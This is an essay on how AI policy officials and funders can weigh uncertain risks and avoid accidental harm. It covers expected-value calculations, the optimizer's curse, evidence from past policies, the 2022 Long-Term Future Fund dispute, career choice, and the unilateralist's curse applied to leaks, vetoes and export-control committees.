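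Understating the risk does harm that this calculation leaves out. It is the minister's job to decide how much the risk matters, and the minister can't do that if an adviser has played it down to sound reasonable. Understatement also makes later requests harder to justify. An official who has described AI as a reliability problem for two years will struggle to explain why emergency powers are needed in the third, and the minister may wonder what else the official has left out.

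Officials can avoid much of this by separating their estimate of the risk from their request. They might say, "I think there is about a 5% chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years, and many specialists would put it lower. This week I'm asking for two more evaluators, which makes sense even if those specialists are right." The minister hears the real estimate and can agree to the request without accepting that estimate. An official who has written publicly about human extinction should tell the minister about that writing before an opponent does.

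## Weighing possible harm against possible good

An official who has given a minister an honest estimate of a risk still has to advise whether a policy to address it is worth the harm the policy might do. There are four common ways to decide: compare expected values, rule out any option that might go very badly, prefer options that look good on several views of the world, or follow the duties of the job whatever the forecast. All four have weaknesses, which matter most when a policy could do enormous good or enormous damage.

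### Expected values when the outcomes are extreme

A bold law that would let an agency block AI models might have a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is worth 2,000 units, and a 1% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,500, perhaps by driving the most dangerous work to a country with no safeguards. Otherwise it would do 2 units of good. Its expected value is 0.01 × 2,000 − 0.01 × 1,500 + 0.98 × 2, or about 7, so the law looks worth passing. But if the chance of disaster is 1.5%, the expected value is 20 − 22.5 + 1.95, or about −0.6. The law breaks even when the chance of disaster is about 1.46%.

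Nobody can estimate a law's risk precisely enough to tell a 1% chance of disaster from a 1.5% chance. If 1,000 comparable laws each had a 1% chance of ending in disaster, about ten would do so on average, but luck alone would produce 15 or more disasters about one time in twelve. Even a record that long could not reliably distinguish the two risks, and AI policy has fewer than ten comparable laws. An official who backed one such law would learn little from the result, because in about 98 cases out of 100 the law would do the same small amount of good whichever estimate was right.

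The calculation is still useful for showing which numbers matter. If the law's ordinary benefit were zero instead of 2, its expected value would still be 5, so an official who spends a month measuring that benefit is studying the wrong thing. The decision also depends on the alternatives. If a milder law would certainly do 5 units of good, the bold law is better only if its chance of disaster is below 1.13%, so an error of about an eighth of a percentage point in estimating that chance would change the decision.

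Extreme harms may be more common than they sound. Many effective altruists believe that the best projects do many times more good than the average one. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that the same reasoning implies that the worst projects do many times more harm than an ordinary failure. A project's effect is usually the product of many separate factors, such as how many people it reaches and how long it lasts. A few projects therefore have very large effects, and if one of the factors determines whether the effect is good or bad, some of those large effects will be harmful.

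Kokotajlo and Oprea also argue that anyone pursuing a big goal might get in the way of a more competent person who would have reached it. The loss is then as large as the success would have been. They accept that this may be less likely than success. If an attempt has a 2% chance of achieving something worth 1,000 units and a 1% chance of preventing someone else from achieving it, its expected value is still positive, at 10 units.

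Kokotajlo and Oprea's most practical conclusion is that a whole class of projects can do net harm even if almost all of them do good. If 99 policies do 10 units of good each and the hundredth does 1,500 units of harm, the average is about −5. Success stories from people with careers in US policy therefore cannot show that such careers do good on average. But Kokotajlo and Oprea also point out that stopping a disastrous project does as much good as a great success. The possibility of very large harm therefore makes it more valuable for an official to block a bad clause, as well as more dangerous to write one.

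### The optimizer's curse

People who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to be disappointed. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. If five proposals are each worth 10 units, and an official's estimates are right on average but have errors with a standard deviation of 20, the highest estimate will be about 33 on average. The official will pick that proposal because of the error, and it will turn out to be worth 10.

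The remedy is to move each estimate towards the value of a typical proposal, and to move rough estimates further than careful ones. For example, proposals of this kind might be worth 10 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If an exciting new idea has an estimated value of 50, but the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 20, the estimate gets a weight of 10² ÷ (10² + 20²) = 0.2. The corrected value is 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 18. If a duller, well-studied idea has an estimated value of 30 and an error of only 5, its estimate gets a weight of 0.8. Its corrected value is 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26, which makes it the better choice.

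AI policy has many exciting, little-studied proposals, so the curse should be severe there. The correction doesn't always favour caution, though. If an official has roughly estimated that a proposal would do terrible harm, it moves that estimate towards the average too.

### What past policies achieved

To correct an estimate in this way, an official needs to know how policies usually turn out. *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, 2020) compares 133 American tax and spending policies from the past half-century. It divides what each policy was worth to the people it affected by its net cost to the government, after subtracting any later savings and extra tax revenue. A cash transfer that changes nobody's behaviour scores 1, and a policy that repays its whole cost scores infinity.

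Spending on the health and education of low-income children scored above 5 on average, where the score is the value of the benefits to recipients divided by the net cost to the government. Many of those policies repaid their cost, and four large expansions of children's health insurance returned an average of $1.78 to the government for each dollar spent. Policies for adults mostly scored between 0.5 and 2. Job training ranged from −0.23 to 1.48. Job Corps, which trains young people at risk of unemployment, scored 0.15 because it gave each participant benefits worth $2,383 at a net cost of $15,886.

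A policy can score below 1 without doing harm, since a government may be willing to pay more than a dollar to give a disabled child a dollar's worth of help. But some policies partly backfired. One that scored 0.72, a Massachusetts scholarship for students with good test scores, led some of them to choose local colleges over more selective ones, and fewer of them graduated.

Hendren and Sprung-Keyser could not work out whether the welfare reforms that American states tested in the 1980s and 1990s had helped the people they were for. The states ran 27 large trials with more than 100,000 families. The reforms offered help with finding work but cut the benefits of people who broke the rules, and the trials did not measure how much families valued the help compared with the cuts.

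Published research also tends to make policies look better than they are. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examines "nudges", small changes such as a clearer letter or a reminder that are meant to get more people to do something. It compares the results of every trial run by two large American teams that test nudges for governments with the results of trials in academic journals. Nudges in the journals raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials. About 70% of the gap arose because researchers and journals had favoured trials with striking results.

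Nudges that backfired had almost disappeared from the journals, as the counts in DellaVigna and Linos's *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"* (2022) show.

| Result of the nudge | In academic journals | In government trials |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, statistically significant | 40 (54%) | 116 (48%) |
| Positive, not significant | 28 (38%) | 79 (33%) |
| Negative, not significant | 6 (8%) | 33 (14%) |
| Negative, statistically significant | 0 | 13 (5%) |

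If no nudge had any effect, chance alone would produce about six significant negative results among 241. Some of the 13 may therefore be flukes, but probably not all. One government team redesigned a website to encourage people to apply to a city board, and the redesign had a negative effect.

Forecasters overestimated the effect of the government nudges. According to DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 draft of *RCTs to Scale*, the median forecast was 4 percentage points, while people who ran such trials for a living forecast 1.95. Asking someone who has run a similar programme is an easy way to improve an estimate.

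Evidence that a policy works may also do little to get it adopted. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) follows up on 73 of these trials, run by 67 city departments. The cities had adopted 10 of the 33 ideas that clearly worked (30%) and 4 of the 16 that had no effect or a negative one (25%), a difference small enough to be chance. Experts had predicted 47% and 11%. Cities had adopted two-thirds of the ideas that changed an existing letter or email, but only 12% of those that needed a new one. If AI agencies behave the same way, an official who wants to use a finding should look for an existing form or procedure to change.

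These figures are only a loose guide to AI policy. A nudge affects one decision, and its result is usually clear within months. None of the 133 policies was a rule about a new technology, and Hendren and Sprung-Keyser left out infrastructure and environmental policy, which might have been closer to AI. An AI policy could also lead foreign governments to speed up their own programmes, a risk that a new scholarship in Massachusetts doesn't carry.

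The figures are also almost useless for estimating the chance of a disaster. Even if AI laws were as safe as nudges, and none of the 241 government nudges had done serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%. That range is wide enough to change whether the bold law in the example is better than the milder one. People probably do expect too much of AI policies, as they do of nudges, and the effect of an AI policy can probably also remain unclear after careful study.

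### When the effects are too uncertain to compare

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asked what to do when nobody can foresee most of an action's consequences. Helping someone across a road slightly changes when they get home, which may eventually change who is born. But those effects are as likely to be good as bad, so Greaves thought it reasonable to ignore them. She used the term "complex cluelessness" for harder cases, where there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no agreed way to weigh them.

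The long-term effects of many AI policies are hard to weigh. Over ten years, export controls on chips might leave the most dangerous models under the control of more careful people, or they might produce a rival industry that American rules can't reach. Nobody knows which effect is larger, but that doesn't mean they cancel out.

An official in this position may only be able to say that the bold law has between a 0.5% and 3% chance of causing a disaster, which puts its expected value between about 14 and −23. Neither supporting nor rejecting the law looks better across that whole range. A cautious official might still reject it, having decided to support only laws that look good across the whole range. But being clueless about a policy is no reason to leave things as they are, because the effects of doing nothing are just as hard to foresee.

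A popular response is to avoid betting on particular policies and build general capacity instead, for example by training more AI specialists for government. DiGiovanni, who has written a series of online essays on the problem, doubts that this helps. He argues that people have only a very coarse understanding of what any concrete plan to build capacity would do, and that such a plan could well have large unintended effects. For instance, more specialists could make a government better at regulating AI, but they could also make it better at building weapons with AI.

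That objection is hard to answer in principle, but research can sometimes narrow the uncertainty enough to settle a decision. If a month's research could show that the bold law's chance of disaster was no higher than 1.4%, the law's expected value would be positive across the whole remaining range. If no research could narrow the range that far, a more precise-looking calculation will not help, and the official needs another way to choose.

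### How people do harm by accident

80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* is about doing good in general, but it singles out AI policy and strategy as possibly the riskiest area the organisation recommends. Its reasons are that people dispute whether the problem is real, the field has not yet established a reputation, success is hard to measure, and much of the work involves coordinating groups with conflicting interests. It describes global health as relatively safe because that field is large, established and often able to measure its results.

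Some of these reasons have become weaker. Most American voters now want AI regulation, so one clumsy official is less likely to discredit the whole subject than when few people had heard of it. But the conflict has become worse. Campaign groups on each side are spending tens of millions of dollars, so opponents have the motive and the money to publicise a mistake.

The article describes six ways in which people do harm without meaning to:

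- **They make a mistake** that someone with more skill or better judgement would have avoided.
- **They damage the reputation** of everyone who works on the same problem.
- **They divert money, staff or attention** from a better project.
- **They lock in a poor choice** while a field is young. 80,000 Hours did this itself by promoting well-paid jobs as a way to fund charities. Many people still think that is its main advice, despite its corrections.
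- **They crowd someone out.** A medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian does harm if a passer-by therefore doesn't call an ambulance.
- **They make coordination harder**, because each newcomer takes up colleagues' time and trust is harder to maintain in a larger group.

Being right does not prevent all of these harms. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis found that doctors could save patients' lives by cleaning their hands, and infections on his ward fell sharply. But he fell out with the hospital, and his colleagues came to think he was a crank and gave up the practice. 80,000 Hours blames his poor communication and bad relationships for thousands of deaths, though his colleagues probably deserve more of the blame. Similarly, an AI specialist who wins an argument about testing by humiliating a department's lawyers could later see the department drop the testing programme.

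The article also gives seven precautions. It wrote them for people who choose their own projects, and officials have less freedom.

| Precaution | How far an official can follow it |
|---|---|
| Rule out options that might do great harm | Partly: superiors choose the options, but the official can recommend against one |
| Don't pursue a single goal too aggressively | Yes, by asking what the policy's target leaves out |
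| Be humble about your own views | Yes, by telling superiors when specialists disagree |
| Gain expertise, training and a network | Mostly before starting, since a minister may need an answer the same day |
| Follow cooperative norms, such as honesty and keeping agreements | Yes, almost always |
| Match your project to your abilities | Partly: managers assign the work, but the official can ask for supervision |
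| Avoid actions that are hard to reverse | Partly, by adding a sunset clause or starting with a trial |

The warning about pursuing one goal is especially useful in government, where officials often have to meet numerical targets. British hospitals once faced a penalty for keeping patients waiting more than four hours, so some asked ambulances to drive more slowly. An official whose manager counts the AI models tested each year could shorten the tests for a similar reason.

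### Ruling out options with a large downside

80,000 Hours recommends dropping any option that might have a big negative impact if the others would not, then choosing the one with the most potential from the rest. Its main argument is that the case for an option with huge harms and even larger benefits depends on the details of an estimate that is probably wrong. The bold law is such an option. Someone who follows the rule would choose the milder law and its certain 5 units. They would give up at most about 2 units of expected value if the 1% estimates are right, and avoid a large loss if the chance of disaster is really 3%.

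The rule works less well when doing nothing is dangerous too. Suppose there is a 3% chance of an AI disaster under present policy. A new law would reduce that to 1%, but would also create a 1% chance of an equally bad disaster of a different kind, so the total risk would be about 2%. An official who rejects any law that might cause a disaster would leave the risk at 3%. Nobody would blame them, because people notice harm caused by a law more easily than harm that a law would have prevented.

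The rule also needs a minimum probability below which a possible disaster doesn't count, since almost any important law could lead to disaster through some chain of events. Setting that minimum means estimating probabilities again, but only roughly. Officials may not be able to tell a 1% chance from a 1.5% chance, but they can often tell one in a hundred from one in a million.

The rule is most useful for choosing between two ways to reach the same goal. Suppose a secretary wants companies to report dangerous abilities in their AI models, and one draft would put all the reports in a single database that a foreign government could steal. The official can drop that draft without estimating how much good the reporting would do.

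### Options that look good on several views

When even rough estimates are impossible, an official can look for a policy that people with very different beliefs would accept. 80,000 Hours suggests options that seem good on many views, or very good on one and roughly neutral on the rest, and advises against anything that would seem crazy on some reasonable view. Jack Clark similarly advises preferring policies that are good in all futures, but he was thinking of uncertainty about what AI will do, and people also disagree about what counts as harm.

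An official might have to choose between two ways of testing AI models before release. Suppose compulsory testing by an intelligence agency is worth +100 to someone worried about catastrophe, −40 to someone worried about lost innovation and −50 to someone worried about civil liberties, while voluntary testing by an independent laboratory is worth +30, +5 and +10 to the same three people. If the official gives all three views equal weight, the compulsory scheme scores about 3 and the voluntary one 15. If the official gives the view focused on catastrophe more than about 43% of the weight and splits the rest equally, the compulsory scheme scores higher. People disagree about the right weights, and it isn't clear that the three people's scores can be compared, because there is no accepted way to measure liberty against safety.

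An official could avoid setting weights by choosing a policy that is acceptable under every reasonable view. But any one of those views could then rule out a policy, so the result depends on who decides which views count as reasonable. This method also favours weak policies, because people have less reason to object to them.

The method is better for improving a policy than for choosing one. The civil libertarian's score of −50 comes mostly from who runs the tests, so having an independent assessor run the compulsory scheme might raise that score to −5 while lowering the other two only slightly. The official would not have found that change by adding up the three scores.

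### Duties that don't depend on the forecast

Officials must obey the law, protect classified information, and give superiors and legislators honest advice, whatever consequences they expect. 80,000 Hours, which usually judges actions by their consequences, comes close to the same position. It warns that people who gain influence will be tempted to do something dishonest or seriously harmful "for the greater good", and says doing so is almost never a good idea.

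One reason is that people calculate badly when they want a particular answer. Suppose an evaluator thinks that exaggerating a test result would lead to a good rule worth 50 units. They put the chance of discovery at 5%, and the resulting loss of trust at 600 units. The expected value is 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 600 = 17.5, which seems to justify the lie. At an 8% chance of discovery, it would be −2. Someone who already wants to exaggerate is likely to choose the lower figure for the chance of discovery. The calculation also omits the harm that would follow if other evaluators reasoned the same way and nobody could rely on any test result.

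Duties also determine who should make the decision. A civil servant can explain a 1% chance of disaster, and how uncertain that estimate is, to the minister, who decides whether the risk is acceptable and has to answer to voters for the choice. This is an advantage over working outside government, where a researcher or campaigner often has nobody to pass the decision to. But it only helps if the civil servant presents all the serious options, since the minister can't choose one that has been left out.

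Duties don't settle most of the hard questions. Both the bold law and the milder one may be lawful, and an honest adviser could recommend either. Duties can also conflict, for instance when a secretary orders an official to withhold a finding that Congress has asked for. And an official who only follows orders can help do great harm. Duties are therefore best used to rule out some actions before the official compares the rest.

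### The dispute over the Long-Term Future Fund

In 2022, people who fund and do policy work argued in public about how much weight to give accidental harm. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to projects that aim to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, posted that August, Sam Hilton (weeatquince, 2022) complained that the fund invited applications for policy work but hardly ever funded projects to influence governments. He knew of five applications that had looked competent to him, and the fund had rejected all five. Some applicants had heard that an anonymous adviser had vetoed their projects, or that the projects carried serious risks that the fund couldn't specify. One worry was that a project might succeed and then be hard to shut down.

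Hilton agreed that avoiding harm was very important, but disagreed with how the fund was trying to do it. The fund seemed to trust only very senior people, who often bring political baggage, while junior people can work unnoticed. If several advisers each have a veto and object to different things, almost nothing gets approved. Refusing money can also increase risk, because a project with a larger budget can hire someone who knows how to handle the press. And a funder who waits may miss a policy window, such as the one that opened with COVID-19.

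Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, said he was probably its member most sceptical of policy work. He had seen quite a few attempts to get smart people into government fail, and many people had told him that it was hard to think clearly once inside government. He also thought that a group trying to place its own people in government was seeking power in a way that was unfair to others and bad for the group's thinking. In his view, policy work had produced hardly any successes for the long-term future. Hilton disagreed, citing the fund's one public policy grant, to a parliamentary group that he believed had improved how Britain manages risks.

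Habryka doubted that vetoes blocked many projects, because the fund rarely consulted more than one or two experts. But he said the fund would probably reject a project if an expert on policy or biological risks opposed it. That partly confirms Hilton's account, since each extra person with a veto lowers a project's chances, just as with a bill.

Asya Bergal, who ran the fund, confirmed in her reply to weeatquince that she set a much higher bar for projects that dealt directly with policymakers than for policy research. She had funded about three in the previous year. She said a project might promote a harmful policy, make an issue partisan, give policymakers a bad impression of people who care about the long-term future, or take up space that a better project needed. Since one group's mistakes could hurt others, she thought it right to consult people already working in policy.

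Ian David Moss, a commenter who had dealt with several similar funders, thought they exaggerated all four. He argued that policy is so hard to change that lobbyists, officials and legislators will stop or dilute most bad ideas. An incompetent project will fail to influence policy and so do little damage, and policymakers hear from so many people that one more group hardly crowds out the others. He objected that funders judged the dangers by general impression, without estimating how likely each was, though he did not ask them to ignore the dangers. He also complained that "the risks of not acting are almost never assessed". If a cautious funder keeps one adviser away from a minister, somebody else will advise the minister, and may be worse.

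Bergal agreed that most grants were very unlikely to lead to harmful policies or partisanship. She still thought that a weak project could leave a bad impression even if it changed no policy, and she had seen projects discourage others from entering a field. But her main reply was that Moss was wrong about the benefits. None of the rejected projects she remembered had seemed likely to do much good, because what they wanted from policymakers wasn't very good, especially on AI. She thought the fund's limited time was better spent on projects that might do a lot of good. Moss accepted that this was fair, and that he knew other funders better than he knew her fund.

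Even a small risk of harm can outweigh a small benefit. A project with a 10% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 20 units of harm has an expected value of zero. If success would do 100 units of good instead, the expected value would be 9 units. Two people who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about whether to fund the project, because they expect success to do different amounts of good.

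Hilton said in September that he and Bergal had talked past each other. He had always had low-risk proposals to suggest, and knew of a database with more than 250. But he agreed that policy work in Britain had very little chance of reducing the most extreme risks from AI, which he thought were still too far outside normal political debate. He expected more from work on pandemics and general preparedness.

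Moss had the better argument about method, because a funder who lists four dangers of acting should also list the dangers of refusing. Bergal may have been right about the individual projects, which outsiders could not examine. But both she and Hilton judged the prospects for AI policy by the politics of 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that November, and the British government held its Bletchley Park summit about a year later. By then, an experienced team with British contacts would have been worth far more than it had seemed in the summer of 2022. No one can know whether any of the rejected applicants would have become such a team, and a team with poor proposals would also have had more chances to do damage.

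### A government post or outside research

The same calculation can help someone choose a career. For example, an applicant might have to choose between a two-year post in the Commerce Department and two years of AI policy research at a think tank. All the figures that follow are invented and count only the difference between the applicant and whoever would otherwise do the job.

In the government post, the applicant would add three percentage points to the chance of a good decision worth 500 units, and one point to the chance of a harmful decision that would do 800 units of harm. The post's expected value is 0.03 × 500 − 0.01 × 800 = 7. At the think tank, there is a 10% chance that officials will adopt a proposal worth 50 units that they would not otherwise have had, and a 1% chance of a mistake that would do 100 units of harm. The research's expected value is 0.1 × 50 − 0.01 × 100 = 4.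 The applicant should take the government post, but several small changes would reverse that.

| What changes | Government post | Outside research | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 4 | Government |
| Added chance of harm is 1.5 points, not 1 | 3 | 4 | Research |
| Added chance of a good decision is 2 points, not 3 | 2 | 4 | Research |
| A harmful decision costs 1,600, not 800 | −1 | 4 | Research |
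| Officials adopt the research with a chance of 20%, not 10% | 7 | 9 | Research |
| A research mistake costs 200, not 100 | 7 | 3 | Government |
| A good decision is worth 1,000, not 500 | 22 | 4 | Government |

The harm from a research mistake hardly affects the comparison, so the applicant can ignore it. The chance of doing harm in government matters much more, and nobody can estimate it to within half a percentage point. But it depends partly on things the applicant can find out by asking the last person in the post what they worked on, who checked their drafts, and whether anyone ever caught a serious error. An experienced lawyer and a second AI specialist will catch mistakes that would get through in an office where the new recruit is the only person who understands the subject.

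How bad a harmful decision is depends on values as well as facts. Someone who thinks that slowing AI would lead to many deaths may double the estimated harm of a mistaken restriction and so prefer research, but someone mainly worried about catastrophe would reject that reason.

The 10% chance of adoption may be too high. The city departments that DellaVigna and colleagues studied had agreed to run the trials themselves, and still adopted only 27% of the ideas. Federal officials have less reason to use a think tank's paper they never asked for. A researcher might have a much better chance if a contact in the department wants the work, so an applicant should ask who is waiting for the research before accepting the offer.

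The order of the two jobs can matter more than any of this. 80,000 Hours generally suggests working in an area for at least one to three years before taking on high-stakes projects. If two years of research would halve the added chance of harm in government, two years in the post would then be worth 15 − 4 = 11. Research followed by government would be worth 4 + 11 = 15, compared with 7 + 7 = 14 for four years in government. But the post may be gone by then. If the applicant would stay in research without it, waiting is better only if their chance of getting the post later is above about 86%.

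That assumes people learn nothing useful in government. If the applicant would learn just as much there, four years in government is worth 7 + 11 = 18, and there is no reason to wait. So a newcomer who would have a good supervisor in the department should probably take the post now. One who would have to work alone there should start with the research, unless they would also have to work alone at the think tank.

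## Consulting others before acting

A good supervisor can stop a new recruit's mistake before it leaves the office, but officials can do some things without anyone's approval, such as giving a document to a reporter. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that well-meaning people will do such things too often if each relies on their own judgement.

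### The unilateralist's curse

The curse arises when several people who all want what is best for everyone can each take the same action alone, and each decides by their own estimate of its value. Some will overestimate it and others will underestimate it. The action happens if at least one person thinks it is worth taking, so the most optimistic person in effect decides for everyone, even if the estimates are right on average. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

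Suppose publishing the details of a dangerous AI ability has a true value of −1. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A person judges publication good only if their error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If any of five people can publish alone, the chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 0.42, so somebody publishes 58% of the time. With ten people, somebody publishes 82% of the time. But if three of the five must agree, publication happens only 3% of the time.

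Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought one or two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly said a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The curse is milder when an action can be undone, but undoing it still wastes effort, and people who disagree may keep reversing one another's actions.

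### When anyone can say no

Giving people vetoes creates the opposite problem, where good actions get blocked. If an action is worth +1 and any one of five people can block it, someone blocks it 58% of the time. The table compares four ways of deciding, assuming the same errors in people's estimates.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful action (−1) goes ahead | Chance that a good action (+1) does not |
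|---|---|---|
| One person | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three of five must agree | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

The same five people can therefore look reckless or timid depending on the rule they use to approve decisions. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) finds this in a mathematical model of companies, where groups that require unanimity have very different attitudes to risk from groups where any one member can approve.

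Sam Hilton, writing as weeatquince, complains that a funder who gives several advisers a veto can end up with a higher bar than any one of them would set, and the table also shows why. Suppose each adviser approves every project they think is worth more than zero. A single adviser would approve a project worth exactly zero half the time. With five vetoes, a project has to be worth about 1.13 to have an even chance of approval. The bar rises because the advisers object to different projects; if they all objected to the same ones, five vetoes would block no more projects than one veto would.

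American export controls use both kinds of rule. The Entity List names foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply. Under a BIS rule, a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or change one. If five departments made errors like those in the example, they would wrongly add a firm 3% of the time and wrongly keep one 58% of the time.

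The imbalance may be sensible if freeing a dangerous firm does much more damage than restricting a harmless one. A department that loses a vote can appeal to two higher bodies and then to the president, so a single veto is not final. But requiring unanimity for removal makes lock-in more likely, because a firm can stay on the list even when most of the committee no longer sees a reason to keep it there.

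In disputes over individual export licences, a chair considers the other agencies' recommendations and then decides, and any agency that disagrees has five days to appeal, according to BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)*. The chair is a Commerce employee. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2024), a member of Congress objected that each agency "should have a voice and a vote" on sales to China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Export Dispute Resolution Act* (2026) would require majority votes on licences for countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and let the chair decide if there was no majority. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by 44 votes to 0 that April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). A vote would protect against one chair's misjudgement, but it would also give a department that knows little about a case the same weight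 as one that knows a lot.

### Three remedies

The five people can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, so the optimist may learn what the others have noticed. This doesn't always work, because people can still disagree after a full discussion, they may not know who else is in a position to act, and sometimes the information they would have to share is itself dangerous.

Someone who can't consult the others can still take their judgment into account by asking how likely the action would be to do good if all the others had decided against it. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and a person who judges it good has an 84% chance of being right. If four others with equally good information have independently judged it bad, the chance that it is good falls below 1%.

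People usually don't know what the others think, so Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much more cautious each should be. In their example, the values of possible actions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If two people can act, each should do so only if they estimate the action's value at above 0.54. If four can act, the threshold rises to 1. For four people, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that somebody takes an action worth −1 from 50% to 9%. An action worth +1 still happens 94% of the time.

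Few people can do this calculation in a real case, so the third remedy is to leave the decision to the group while keeping one's own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow an existing law or hold a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though it wouldn't protect the group from that person's mistakes. If no vote is possible, a person can choose to act only if they think a majority would approve. 80,000 Hours similarly advises holding back when most people in the field would disagree.

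In 1974, American microbiologists deferred to a group decision to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, even though any laboratory could have carried on. The pause lasted until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

The result of a vote depends on who takes part. If only people able to take the action can vote, enthusiasts may be overrepresented, because sceptics didn't try to acquire the ability. For example, a vote among companies that can build a dangerous model would leave out the public and everyone who had decided not to try to build one.

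### The case for acting alone

In 1971, the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. If he had deferred to that majority, the public might not have learned how badly the war was going.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that such cases are common, and that loyalty, fear of punishment and hope of promotion already put people under heavy pressure to conform. A general rule of deference would add to that pressure. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm over history, though they suspect that people remember its successes better than its failures. They also point out that the curse could be real and still useful if it offsets a tendency to defer too much.

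Ellsberg's case doesn't fit the model well, however. As one reader of the essay noted, most of those who chose not to leak the papers were involved in what the papers revealed. Their silence was therefore weak evidence about the public interest. An official who thinks colleagues are hiding something shouldn't give weight to their opinions, but can still get a second opinion from someone with nothing to hide, such as an inspector general. Another reader suggested the rule "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which lets the group draw on independent opinions.

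### When the people consulted think alike

Consulting five people helps much less if they all make the same mistake. Suppose the five people in the first example read the same briefing, which overstates the action's value by 1.5 units. Their estimates then centre on +0.5 instead of −1. One person would wrongly approve the action 69% of the time, and a majority of the five would do so 83% of the time. Voting reduces the effect of their individual errors but not of the shared one, so consulting more people here makes the wrong decision more likely.

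The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, for example, found that officials across several governments and departments had made the same three serious mistakes in planning for pandemics. They thought the country was well prepared, assumed that preparing for influenza would be enough, and did not examine in advance how well measures such as lockdowns would work. An international index had ranked Britain second in the world for health security in 2019. Yet Public Health England, the agency responsible for infectious diseases, had only ever planned for a few hundred cases.

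Many witnesses blamed groupthink, though two, including the head of the UK Health Security Agency, rejected that explanation. The inquiry noted that the word only describes an outcome. Part of the cause was that advisers answered only the questions they were given. One scientist, Wendy Barclay, said she had assumed, without knowing, that other committees were discussing matters hers was not. An official who gets the same answer from four committees should therefore check whether any of them had raised the difficult questions.

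AI specialists in government are especially likely to make the same mistakes as one another. Many have read the same papers, trained through the same fellowships and taken money from the same few foundations. A Senate aide who asks five former colleagues about a licensing bill may hear much the same opinion from all of them. The aide would probably learn more by asking just one of them, along with a chip engineer and a lawyer who dislikes regulation. The aide should also ask each person before they hear the others' views.

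### Where the curse applies in government

Leaks and public statements fit the model best, because any of several people can make them and nobody can take them back. If ten officials know how an AI model could help an attacker, keeping the secret depends on the judgement of the one who most underestimates the danger. Orders that one agency can issue alone, including the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter about Anthropic's models, also fit fairly well. The more agencies have such powers, the more likely one is to use them when it shouldn't.

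In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong argues that institutions already control the curse in much of ordinary life. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories.

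A bill that needs many approvals is more like the malaria drug. A committee aide with an unusual but promising idea can usually write it up, because members, departments and lobbyists will have many chances to stop it. At that stage, the greater risk is that somebody will veto a good idea. But this depends on the later reviewers examining the idea. A paragraph added late to a defence bill may become law without most members reading it, and an advocate who offers the paragraph to ten offices needs only one to accept it, so the model applies to such a law almost as well as to a leak.

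A state can also act alone in a way that affects the whole country, if companies apply its rules nationwide. Its legislature may have followed its own procedures and still be the most optimistic of the fifty about the law's effects. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about countries, since deferring to national law still leaves each country able to act alone.

### Formal checks and the evidence for them

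The main check on American regulations is review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office in the White House budget agency. It reads significant draft rules from most agencies, sends them to other departments and can return them for more work. For the largest rules, agencies have to write an impact assessment, which estimates costs and benefits and compares alternatives. Sunstein (2013), who had run the office, wrote that much of its daily work is resolving other departments' concerns and making sure that agencies consider public comments and alternatives, and that the analysis of costs and benefits is not the main issue for most rules. Revesz (2024), who ran the office under President Biden, also saw it as a way to bring in knowledge from outside government.

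OIRA's review changes rules. GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003), a report by Congress's auditors, examined 85 health, safety and environmental rules that agencies had changed or withdrawn, or that OIRA had returned, over one year. OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them, almost always by changing their costs or benefits or the estimates of these. The share would be lower among all the rules OIRA reviewed, because the auditors left out those that passed review unchanged.

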